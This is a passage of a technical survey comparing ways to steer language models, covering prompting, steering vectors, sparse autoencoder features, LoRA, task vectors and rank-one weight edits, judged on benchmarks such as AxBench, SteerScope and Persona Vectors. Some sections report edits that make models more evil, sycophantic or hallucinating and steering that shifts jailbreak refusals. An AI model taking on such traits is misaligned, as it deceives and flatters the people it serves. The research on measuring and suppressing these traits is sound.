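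Each method then answers ten everyday instructions per concept. If the method has a steering factor, five of these instructions serve to choose the best of 14 factors for that concept, and the other five provide the score. GPT-4o-mini judges the replies, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of its scores for the concept, the instruction and fluency, each from 0 to 2. A reply with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets:

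3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5

The ordinary mean would be 1.67. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. An otherwise perfect answer that never mentions the concept therefore scores 0, and so does a reply that repeats the concept endlessly.

Despite its name, the instruction score measures only whether the reply is on the same topic as the instruction, so a fluent wrong answer can get full marks. This is clear from the judge's prompts, which Yang and colleagues reuse and print in full.

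These were the main results in January 2025:

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | not tested | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
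| Difference-in-means vector | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Vector trained at a factor of one | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The AxBench paper introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector both to recognise a concept in a text and to add that concept to a reply. During training, the strength of the addition depends on how far the activations already point along the vector, but in use the module adds the same amount everywhere.

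Prompting had the highest average score, but its lead came entirely from the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, LoReFT scored about the same as prompting. Full fine-tuning was tested only on the smaller model and on 20 concepts, so its average is not comparable with the others. The result in the last row reflects the mismatch between factor and learning rate that Bao and colleagues later analysed, so it is little evidence about trained vectors in general.

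AxBench also tests whether a method can detect concepts in text. The linear probe, a classifier whose weights are also used as a steering vector, ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time. This made it one of the best detectors, but it was also one of the worst steering methods. A direction that separates two sets of activations does not necessarily affect what the later layers compute.

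### Catching up with prompting

Later methods closed most of the gap on this benchmark within about a year. The table gives their scores at layer 20 and the original score for prompting. Wu and colleagues trained the three RePS modules on preference pairs, and Sun and colleagues built HyperSteer. Heyman and Vandeputte trained the vectors in the last two rows, which act at every layer, to reproduce the activations that a prompt causes.

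| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| HyperSteer with cross-attention | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Constant vectors at every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Gated vectors at every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Jin and colleagues' flow method, FLAS, scored higher still on Gemma-2-2B, at 1.025, and Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vectors slightly exceeded prompting on Qwen2.5-32B.

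Several of these leads are small. The studies took the prompting score from AxBench and ran only their own methods, so differences in the sampled instructions or the judge's behaviour could account for a few hundredths of a point. HyperSteer matched prompting only on descriptions from its training set. On new descriptions it scored 0.608 and 0.934, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. The gated vectors have the clearest lead, which Heyman and Vandeputte attribute to stronger expression of the concept. On Gemma-2-2B, the answers also became noticeably less relevant.

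Larger models restored prompting's advantage. Wu and colleagues tested RePS on two Gemma-3 models:

| Method | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.651 | 0.436 |

These scores are not comparable with those for Gemma-2, because the test used 100 concepts and allowed replies of up to 768 tokens instead of 128. Within the table, the simplest module scores highest and the modules with more parameters score lower. Wu and colleagues suspect that a longer search for training settings would have helped LoRA and LoReFT, although they had already done 168 runs for each combination of module and objective.

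AxBench's main score does not cover suppressing a behaviour, such as flattery, so the RePS study rewrote the test instructions to invite the concept and rewarded replies that avoided it. Prompting again did better, scoring 1.258 on Gemma-3-27B compared with 1.031 for a vector used with a negative factor. The vector did better when the user told the model to ignore its instructions. In a test with 20 rules, such as always including a telephone number, an instruction placed before the user's message scored 0.275 on the 27B model and the vector scored 0.734. Larger models more readily followed the user's request to ignore the earlier instruction.

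### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

AxBench's subtitle states that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, and researchers who work with sparse autoencoders have since contested this. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Each position in the list is called a feature and has its own direction in the residual stream, which a developer can use as a steering vector. Training needs no labelled examples and supplies thousands of directions, but someone then has to find out what each one means.

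AxBench took its features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma-2 models, and the features' labels from Neuronpedia, a website where language models describe each feature. AxBench also used these labels as its list of concepts, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. The AxBench paper acknowledges that the labels often describe single words and miss more abstract meanings, and that this explains part of the low scores.

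Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that many features were the wrong kind. Some features mainly detect a pattern in the input, while others mainly influence the next word. When the researchers amplified a feature that responds to the word "primary", Gemma began to repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase. A feature that promotes "hair" produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair. Arad and colleagues separate the two kinds with an output score:

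1. Convert the feature's direction into token scores with the model's own output matrix, and keep the 20 highest tokens.
2. Give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly.
3. Find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's new prediction, with rank r and probability p, and compute (1 − r/V)p, where V is the size of the vocabulary.
4. Subtract the same quantity for the unmodified model.

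Features with high output scores are rare in early layers and common in later ones. On AxBench with Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave these results:

| Features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to AxBench's figures. But much of that gain was already present in their own rerun without filtering. Filtering raised the rerun's score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. They attribute the difference between their unfiltered result and AxBench's to a different sample of instructions or to an unstable judge. Their method of applying a feature also differs from AxBench's, which may contribute.

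Filtering also changes the average by excluding concepts whose features steer badly, while the scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 (0.602 and 0.630 at layer 20) cover all the concepts. The filtered score therefore shows how well a developer can do with the features that work. Filtering does not help a developer who wants less flattery if there is no good feature for flattery.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They ran posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums through Gemma-2-9B and matched each feature to the tags that users had given the posts. They labelled a feature "baseball", for example, if it was active throughout posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. They discarded rare tags and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, the selected features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA but below prompting.

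The comparison with LoRA is uneven because nobody trained a LoRA on the new topics. Topics such as baseball are simpler than many AxBench concepts, and prompting also scored higher on them than on Neuronpedia's labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned each feature's strength on more instructions than AxBench used. Their better evidence is that features came close to prompting on the same topics when scored on the concept alone. The gap in overall score must then come mainly from less relevant or less fluent replies, which fits their description of feature steering as "controlled damage".

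Both replies show that some features steer far better than you would expect from AxBench's average. Training a vector is still the safer option for a behaviour chosen in advance. The RePS vector scored 0.892 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, averaged over all 500 concepts.

### SteerScope: counting the wider side effects

AxBench's three scores would miss a model that stays fluent and on topic but makes arithmetic errors. SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, keeps AxBench's judge and adds tests for other changes in the model's behaviour. It evaluates 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B using 15 measures: one of concept expression, eleven of side effects, and three of transfer to new languages and dependence on training data. A further control, which adds the difference between two random halves of the examples, had almost no effect.

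DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the training replies, 72 pairs for each of 500 concepts. This removes a possible bias in AxBench, where GPT-4o-mini judged methods that had learned from its own writing. These are the tests of side effects:

| Test | What it measures | Concepts | Questions per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the reply is on topic | 500 | 10 |
| Fluency | Whether the reply reads well | 500 | 10 |
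| MMLU | Knowledge | 500 | 20 |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing true answers over common falsehoods | 500 | 20 |
| BBQ (two scores) | Social bias, with and without enough information to answer | 500 | 20 in total |
| SuperGLUE | Understanding of language | 50 | 160 |
| MATH | The easiest level of competition problems | 50 | 20 |
| IFEval | Obeying exact instructions about form | 50 | 20 |
| JailbreakBench (two scores) | Complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones | 50 | 20 of each |

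The intervention stays on during every test, so a vector for apple trees also acts while the model solves equations.

Several activation methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, but whenever one did, it also caused more side effects on average. This held for both models at every steering factor. Gated vectors at every layer raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

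Those gated vectors had already beaten prompting on AxBench, and they beat it again on the overall score when Yang and colleagues reran both. The table shows how scores changed from those of the unmodified Gemma-2-9B on English instructions, for concepts that concern ordinary text. All scores run from 0 to 2, and each adjustable method uses the factor that gave it the best overall score.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Overall gain |
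|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated vectors, every layer | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| Gated vector, layer 20 | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
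| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

A lead on AxBench can disappear in the composite because AxBench doesn't measure nine of the composite's eleven tests. The gated vectors lose 10% of the range in relevance and 5% in fluency, but each test counts for one eleventh of the composite, so these losses account for only about 0.014 of the 0.12. To account for the rest, the other nine tests must have worsened by roughly 13% of their range on average. This estimate is rough because the table covers fewer concepts than the composite does.

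HyperSteer and FLAS, by contrast, scored below prompting even overall, although each had matched or beaten prompting in its own study. The training data and the way of choosing the factor differed, so this shows that the earlier results depend on the set-up, but doesn't refute them.

The fixed prompt tells the model to include the concept even where it makes no sense. On the larger model, this produced the strongest concept expression in the table but made the responses considerably less relevant. On Gemma-2-2B, the fixed prompt had a weaker effect than the prompt written for each concept. Rewording a prompt can therefore shift the balance between concept expression and relevance, as changing a steering factor does, but less predictably.

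Yang and colleagues suggest that prompting works well because it uses the model's existing ability to follow instructions. That fits Heyman and Vandeputte's finding that a prompt changes some tokens strongly and barely affects others. A prompt can leave the answer to a multiple-choice question unchanged, while most vectors act on every token whatever the task. The most successful activation method in the table is also the one trained to copy a prompt's effects.

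### Why trained interventions did better than untrained ones

Trained interventions generally balanced efficacy and side effects better than those computed from activations. On Gemma-2-9B, the trained RePS and single gated vectors gained 0.88 and 0.93 overall, while the untrained difference-in-means vector gained 0.35. All three act only at layer 20, so the number of layers doesn't explain the gap. A badly chosen strength is also an unlikely cause. SteerScope uses one strength for all concepts, but AxBench chose one for each concept and reported a similar score of 0.32 for the difference-in-means vector.

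Yang and colleagues attribute this to the feedback that training provides about the result. A difference-in-means vector includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples, such as their length or tone, and is calculated without measuring its effect on the output. Training on replies penalises a vector that makes the wanted reply less likely.

Training helps on average but doesn't guarantee a good result, and the training objective has to concern the model's output. SteerScope's linear probe is trained only to tell two sets of activations apart. It gained 0.21 on Gemma-2-9B, less than the difference-in-means vector. ReFT-r1, which is trained on replies, gained 0.58 overall but lost 0.91 points of relevance, more than any other method in this test.

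### Where LoRA and full fine-tuning fall

On Gemma-2-9B, LoRA and full fine-tuning expressed the concept less strongly than the prompt written for it, and they also lost more relevance and fluency. On these three measures, prompting was simply better. On Gemma-2-2B there was a trade-off:

| Method on Gemma-2-2B | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated vectors, every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
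| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

When all eleven side effects are weighted about equally, neither method produced both stronger concept expression and smaller side effects than prompting on either model. Changing the weights did not avoid the side effects of changing the activations.

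This is a narrow test of both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The LoRA had rank 4 and acted in four layers, at a single strength, and its learning rate on the larger model was more than five times that on the smaller one. AxBench had used a similar module, whose score also fell slightly from the smaller model to the larger. Full fine-tuning covered only 20 concepts in the main tests and, in these tables, 13 on the smaller model and 15 on the larger. It had 72 example replies per concept, which is little data for a method that adjusts billions of weights. The results are better evidence about fine-tuning on a few dozen examples of one concept than about fine-tuning on a large, varied dataset that also exercises the model's other abilities.

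### How much depends on the choices in SteerScope

The composite gives each of the eleven tests the same weight, which is a choice about what matters. Complying with ten more harmful requests in a hundred counts as much as answering ten more knowledge questions wrongly. An improvement on one test can also offset damage on another. Yang and colleagues checked the weighting by drawing a million random sets of weights and recomputing the comparison for each:

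| Type of weighting | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Any weighting equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Concentrated on a few tests | 88.61% | 92.07% |

The percentages give the share of draws in which no other method had both stronger concept expression and smaller side effects than prompting. The conclusion therefore depends little on the weights, except for a developer who cares about only one or two of the tests. The check does not cover the choice of the eleven tests or the assumption that an intervention stays on all the time. A developer who can switch a module off for mathematics would avoid its side effects there.

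The judge is less reliable for single replies than for averages. In the AxBench study, five people each rated 30 replies. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.57 and with the judge's at 0.58, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed among themselves, which was only moderately. Jørgensen and Hansen found replies that clearly contained the concept but received a concept score of 0. Such errors matter less over thousands of replies if they affect all methods equally, but nobody has tested thoroughly whether they do. In SteerScope, the judge scores the concept and two of the eleven side effects, relevance and fluency. Seven of the other side-effect scores come from fixed answers or rules. A second language model supplies the remaining two by judging replies to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones.

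Both models are small and date from 2024. Larger models follow prompts better, as the Gemma-3 results show, which would increase prompting's advantage. But they may also tolerate steering better, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown.

Yang and colleagues chose layer 20 to match earlier studies, but it lies 77% of the way through Gemma-2-2B and only 48% of the way through Gemma-2-9B. In AxBench, single-layer methods did clearly worse at layer 20 of the smaller model than at layer 10. The difference-in-means vector, for example, scored 0.178 at layer 20 and 0.297 at layer 10. SteerScope therefore probably understates how well these methods work on Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 was the better of the two layers that AxBench tested, and prompting still did better than the single-layer methods.

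### Unintended changes in safety

The methods rank differently across the eleven tests, especially on the smaller model. The ranking on refusal of harmless requests had a weak or negative correlation with the rankings on most other tests. A method that preserves knowledge and fluency can still make the model refuse too many harmless requests, and an average over the eleven tests can hide this.

SteeringSafety, a benchmark that Siu and colleagues presented in 2026, examines nine aspects of safety and how steering one behaviour changes the others. Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that concepts are entangled, meaning that a change aimed at one can alter another that seems unrelated. For example, Tang and colleagues found that persona vectors changed which requests a model refused. A developer who reduces flattery should therefore also test refusals, bias and truthfulness, and look at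 each result separately.

### Prompts and vectors together

SteerScope compares prompting and steering as alternatives, but a developer can use both. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested the combination on summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They tried to control the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, and computed a difference-in-means vector for each property from 100 pairs of texts.

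The vectors controlled the first three properties on all the datasets. Toxicity appeared only at steering factors of about 2 and above, probably because safety training works against it, and at those factors the text was already degrading. For the other properties, beyond a factor of 2 in either direction, models first invented facts that suited the target, such as good news in a summary meant to be positive, and then repeated words associated with the target. Larger models' text degraded less at the same factor.

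On the smallest Llama model, summaries of news articles had an average sentiment of −0.08 with a neutral prompt. A prompt asking for optimism raised this to 0.27. A steering vector raised it to 0.20 at a factor of 1 and to 0.79 at a factor of 2. On larger models, prompting and steering were about equally strong. Prompts had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries.

Combining a prompt with a steering vector gave stronger control than either method alone, and the best balance between control and quality at moderate steering factors. With Gemma 3 12B, a matching prompt and a factor of 0.5 shifted the average sentiment to about 0.5, while the vector alone needed a factor of about 1.5. A smaller factor does less damage, which is probably why the combination preserves quality better. The advantage shrank at higher factors. Braun and colleagues relied on automatic measures. They also used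 only untrained vectors, so the study doesn't show how much a prompt would add to a trained module.

Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments with formatting instructions fill part of that gap. The table compares a prompt alone with the same prompt plus a gated vector at one layer, trained on example replies:

| Model | Instructions followed, prompt | Instructions followed, both | Coherence, prompt | Coherence, both |
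|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 89.8% | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8% | 83.2% | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 85.5% | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% | 93.1% | 94.8 | 94.6 |

Even the constant vector, which did almost nothing by itself on Gemma-2-9B, raised the share of instructions followed from 85.7% to 91.5% when combined with the prompt. A vector too weak to produce a behaviour alone can apparently still reinforce an instruction that asks for it. Coherence fell negligibly on Gemma-2-9B but substantially on Mistral-7B, so the benefit depends on the model. SteerScope did not include such combinations, and none of these studies measured their effects on knowledge, mathematics or safety.

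## Experiments that edit the weights directly

LoRA and full fine-tuning entered those benchmarks as finished models, each at a single strength. A developer can also extract the change that fine-tuning made and reuse it. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, number by number, gives a task vector τ. Adding a multiple of τ to the original weights θ gives an edited model:

θ′ = θ + λτ

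A steering factor λ of 1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0.5 gives weights halfway between the original and fine-tuned models, and a negative factor moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

### Subtracting and adding task vectors

To remove a behaviour this way, a developer first trains the model to show more of it. In *Editing models with task arithmetic*, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They measured toxicity in 1,000 generated texts, and perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better:

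| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector for toxicity subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

The last method removed toxicity only by destroying the model. A random vector of the same size as the task vector had almost no effect, so the direction of the edit matters as well as its size.

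Task vectors can also be added together. With CLIP as an image classifier, adding the vectors for two tasks kept 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and adding the vectors for all eight tasks kept 91.2%. The vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, so adding one changed little along the direction of another. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this near-perpendicularity a critical assumption behind addition, and says that subtracting too large a multiple of a task vector can damage the model's general ability.

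Personality traits overlap more than image tasks do. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dialogues showing high or low levels of five traits, such as extraversion, to get ten task vectors, one for each level of each trait. When they applied one vector at a time, the correlation between the steering factor and the trait score was above 0.9. When they merged vectors for all five traits, the average correlation fell to 0.58. Randomly dropping half of each vector's entries and scaling up the rest raised it to 0.65, still below the 0.83 they got from prompting.

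Subtraction did not reliably reverse these traits. Subtracting the high-extraversion vector lowered extraversion from 2.80 to 1.35 on a five-point scale, as intended. Subtracting a low-trait vector should raise the trait's score. The paper's text states that it did, but its table lists scores below the unmodified model's for all five traits. The edited models also gave replies such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". All ten vectors came from training on conversations, so subtracting one probably removes some conversational ability along with the trait.

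Conversely, a developer can turn a weight change into a steering vector. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, trained LoRA modules for three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. To derive each vector, they calculated how the activations at one layer begin to change as the LoRA's steering factor rises from zero, and averaged this over many prompts. Across all combinations of the three styles and three models, the merged LoRAs produced the requested style 78% of the time, the vectors derived from them 43%, and difference-in-means vectors 27%. The merged LoRAs acted at every layer and the vectors at only one, which may explain much of the gap. The test measured only whether a style appeared, so it doesn't compare side effects.

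### Editing a fact

ROME and MEMIT also change stored weights, but they edit individual facts instead of a general behaviour. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME changes one MLP output matrix W:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The key k is the input that W receives at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over texts with different words before the name. The value v is the output that would make the model answer "Paris", and ROME finds it by gradient descent. The edited matrix W′ maps k exactly to v. The matrix C summarises the inputs that W receives on Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ reduces the edit's effect on common inputs so that it disturbs other facts less.

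ROME inserts one fact at a time, whereas MEMIT inserts many together and spreads the change over several layers. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022) used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J, and the model then gave the right answer for 96.7% of them. When they inserted the same facts one after another with ROME, the model gave the right answer for 21.0%.

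No single phrase like "Space Needle" marks the prompts where a model might flatter the user. An edit that reduces flattery has to work for poems, business plans and medical worries, so the developer needs a change that responds to typical inputs instead of a single key.

### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

Task vectors meet this need, but someone has to fine-tune a model for every behaviour. Perin and colleagues avoid the fine-tuning by calculating an edit from a steering vector. For each attention output matrix W in a chosen range of layers, they proceed as follows:

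1. Compute the difference-in-means vector for the trait at the matrix's output and scale it to length one. This is the output direction s.
2. Average the inputs that W receives on the same replies. This is the typical input μ.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of W, which TinyLoRA also uses. It gives input directions v₁, v₂, … and a strength σ₁, σ₂, … for each.
4. Combine the input directions into one vector: q = Σ sign(μ·vᵢ) σᵢ vᵢ.
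5. Replace W with W + α s qᵀ, where α is the steering factor.

For any input x, the edit adds α(q·x)s to the output. The movement is always along s, and the number q·x determines its size and sign. For the typical input, that number is:

q·μ = Σ σᵢ |μ·vᵢ|

The sign term ensures that no term in this sum is negative, so adding the edit pushes the typical input towards the trait and subtracting it pushes the input away. The sign term also gives the same q whether the software that computes the decomposition returns vᵢ or −vᵢ.

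Before scaling by α, the weights σᵢ give the edit the same overall size as W, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared entries. With α = 0.04, the edit is 4% as large as W. It can still have a strong effect because it is concentrated in a single direction. If a matrix with 4,096 inputs and outputs amplified every direction equally, a 4% edit would amplify inputs along q about 2.6 times as much as the matrix itself does.

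### A two-by-two example

Let W be the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Its input directions are v₁ = (1, 0), with strength 3, and v₂ = (0, 1), with strength 1. Suppose the typical input is μ = (1, −4) and the steering vector is s = (0.6, 0.8).

The typical input has a positive component along v₁ and a negative one along v₂, so q = (3, −1). The edit s qᵀ has rows (1.8, −0.6) and (2.4, −0.8). The squares of its entries add up to 10, as do those of W.

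With α = 0.1, the edited matrix has the rows (3.18, −0.06) and (0.24, 0.92). It turns μ into (3.42, −3.44), while the original matrix turns it into (3, −4). The difference is (0.42, 0.56), which is 0.7 times s. Without the sign term, q would be (3, 1) and q·μ would be −1, so the edit would push the typical input away from the trait.

The construction guarantees the direction of the change only for the average input, so the output for other inputs can still move the wrong way. For x = (1, 4), for example, q·x is −1, and the output moves by −0.1 times s.

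The edit has the form of a rank-1 LoRA whose numbers are calculated rather than trained. The stored change is input-independent, as *WAQS* describes earlier training-free edits, but the effect of Perin and colleagues' edit varies with q·x.

### How Steer2Edit differs

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, also build rank-one edits from difference-in-means vectors, but they edit individual attention heads and MLP neurons. For a component with weights W, the edit is:

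λ s kᵀ, where k is Wᵀs scaled to length one

The number k·x is proportional to s·(Wx), the amount the component already writes along s for input x. Steer2Edit therefore strengthens or weakens what the component already does. Perin and colleagues' q doesn't depend on s, so their edit can write along s even where the original matrix wrote nothing in that direction.

Steer2Edit sets λ separately for each component from g, the cosine similarity between s and the component's average output:

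λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρa, 0) / (ρ(1 − a))

Here ρ limits the total amount of editing, and a controls how many components stay unedited. A component is unedited if |g| is below ρa. In the example above, the average output is (3, −4) and g is −0.28. If |g| = 0.28 exceeds ρa, λ is negative and the edit shrinks an output that points against s, which also moves the typical output towards the trait.

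In their own tests, Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three steering methods at equal performance on other tasks. It beat the best of them by 17.2% at refusing jailbreak prompts and 9.8% on truthfulness, and it shortened reasoning by 12.2%. The edits for safety and truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over MLP neurons in many layers.

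### Raising and suppressing three traits

Perin and colleagues compared these methods on the Persona Vectors test set, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025. For each trait, the test set has 20 questions and system prompts that tell the model to show the trait. GPT-4.1-mini scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

To test whether a method can raise a trait, Perin and colleagues collected ten replies to each question without any such system prompt. They searched over settings for the steering vector, Steer2Edit and their own edit, and kept the one with the highest trait score among those with coherence of at least 70. The steering vector acted at one layer. The task vectors came from LoRA fine-tuning on replies that showed the trait.

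| Trait score when raising | Unmodified | Steering vector | Steer2Edit | Perin and colleagues' edit | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, evil | 0.0 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucinating | 17.0 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophantic | 3.6 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 94.6 | 89.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, evil | 0.0 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 62.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, hallucinating | 11.5 | 89.0 | 94.2 | 99.8 | 74.0 |
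| Qwen-2.5-7B, sycophantic | 4.4 | 90.5 | 50.4 | 89.8 | 60.1 |

For suppression, they added a system prompt that demanded the trait, reversed the sign of each edit and kept the strength that had worked best for raising it. Lower scores are better here:

| Trait score when suppressing | Unmodified | Steering vector | Steer2Edit | Perin and colleagues' edit | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
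| Llama-3.1-8B, evil | 95.4 | 58.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucinating | 97.5 | 79.1 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophantic | 92.1 | 53.7 | 5.3 | 14.6 | 32.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, evil | 69.9 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 24.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, hallucinating | 79.9 | 38.6 | 34.3 | 0.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, sycophantic | 64.7 | 10.9 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 10.5 |

The unmodified Llama scores 68.3% on MMLU and 77.1% on GSM8K, and Qwen scores 71.8% and 78.5%. The next table gives the average change over the six combinations of model and trait, in percentage points:

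| Method | MMLU, raising | GSM8K, raising | MMLU, suppressing | GSM8K, suppressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | −0.5 | −2.8 | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| Steer2Edit | −6.2 | −6.6 | −11.1 | −15.4 |
| Perin and colleagues' edit | −0.2 | −1.9 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Task vector | −1.4 | −3.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Steering was the best training-free method for raising a trait in only one case, sycophancy in Qwen, where it led by less than a point. Task vectors made both models considerably more evil than Perin and colleagues' edit did, but in Llama they also lowered GSM8K from 77.1% to 60.0% and MMLU to 65.2%. They raised the other two traits less than the edit did, and suppressed every trait less. Perin and colleagues list no search over task vector strengths, so a larger factor might have narrowed the gap.

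Steer2Edit suppressed sycophancy in Llama better than Perin and colleagues' edit, but MMLU fell to 62.2%, compared with 68.4%. When it suppressed hallucination in Qwen, GSM8K fell to 0.8%, MMLU to about the level of guessing, and coherence to 0.1 out of 100. This case accounts for most of Steer2Edit's average loss in the last two columns.

### Is the comparison fair to steering?

The methods differed in coherence even though each had to score at least 70. When used to raise hallucination in Llama, Perin and colleagues' edit scored 73.9 for coherence, Steer2Edit 86.6 and steering 78.1. Some of the edit's lead in trait score may therefore come from a greater loss of coherence. For sycophancy in Llama, steering and the weight edit both worked best at the largest factor tested, so larger factors might have worked better still.

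The comparison also favours the edit because it covered more layers, 6 to 17 in Llama. But the edit still did better when both methods acted at a single layer, so Perin and colleagues conclude that its advantage comes from encoding the intervention in the weights.

That explanation is incomplete, because storing a steering vector in the weights as a bias doesn't change its effect. A more likely cause is that the edit's strength varies between tokens with q·x, as it does with a gate. Testing this would require replacing q·x with its average while keeping everything else the same.

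Editing the MLP output matrices gave weaker control and less coherent text than editing the attention outputs, and editing both did not consistently help. Edits to middle layers had the strongest effect on the traits, while edits to early layers lowered MMLU scores more. The method also worked on two newer models, Gemma-4-E2B and Ministral-3-14B, where it raised the evil score to 84.0 and 68.5, respectively, and the scores for the other two traits above 90.

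### Suppressing several traits at once

Because each edit is a matrix of the same shape as W, a developer can add edits for different traits. Perin and colleagues combined the edits for all three traits in Llama, again with system prompts that demanded the traits:

| Method | Evil | Hallucinating | Sycophantic | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | 17.1 | 56.2 | 28.3 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
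| Steer2Edit | 0.5 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 39.3% | 32.3% |
| Perin and colleagues' edits | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 68.4% | 79.2% |
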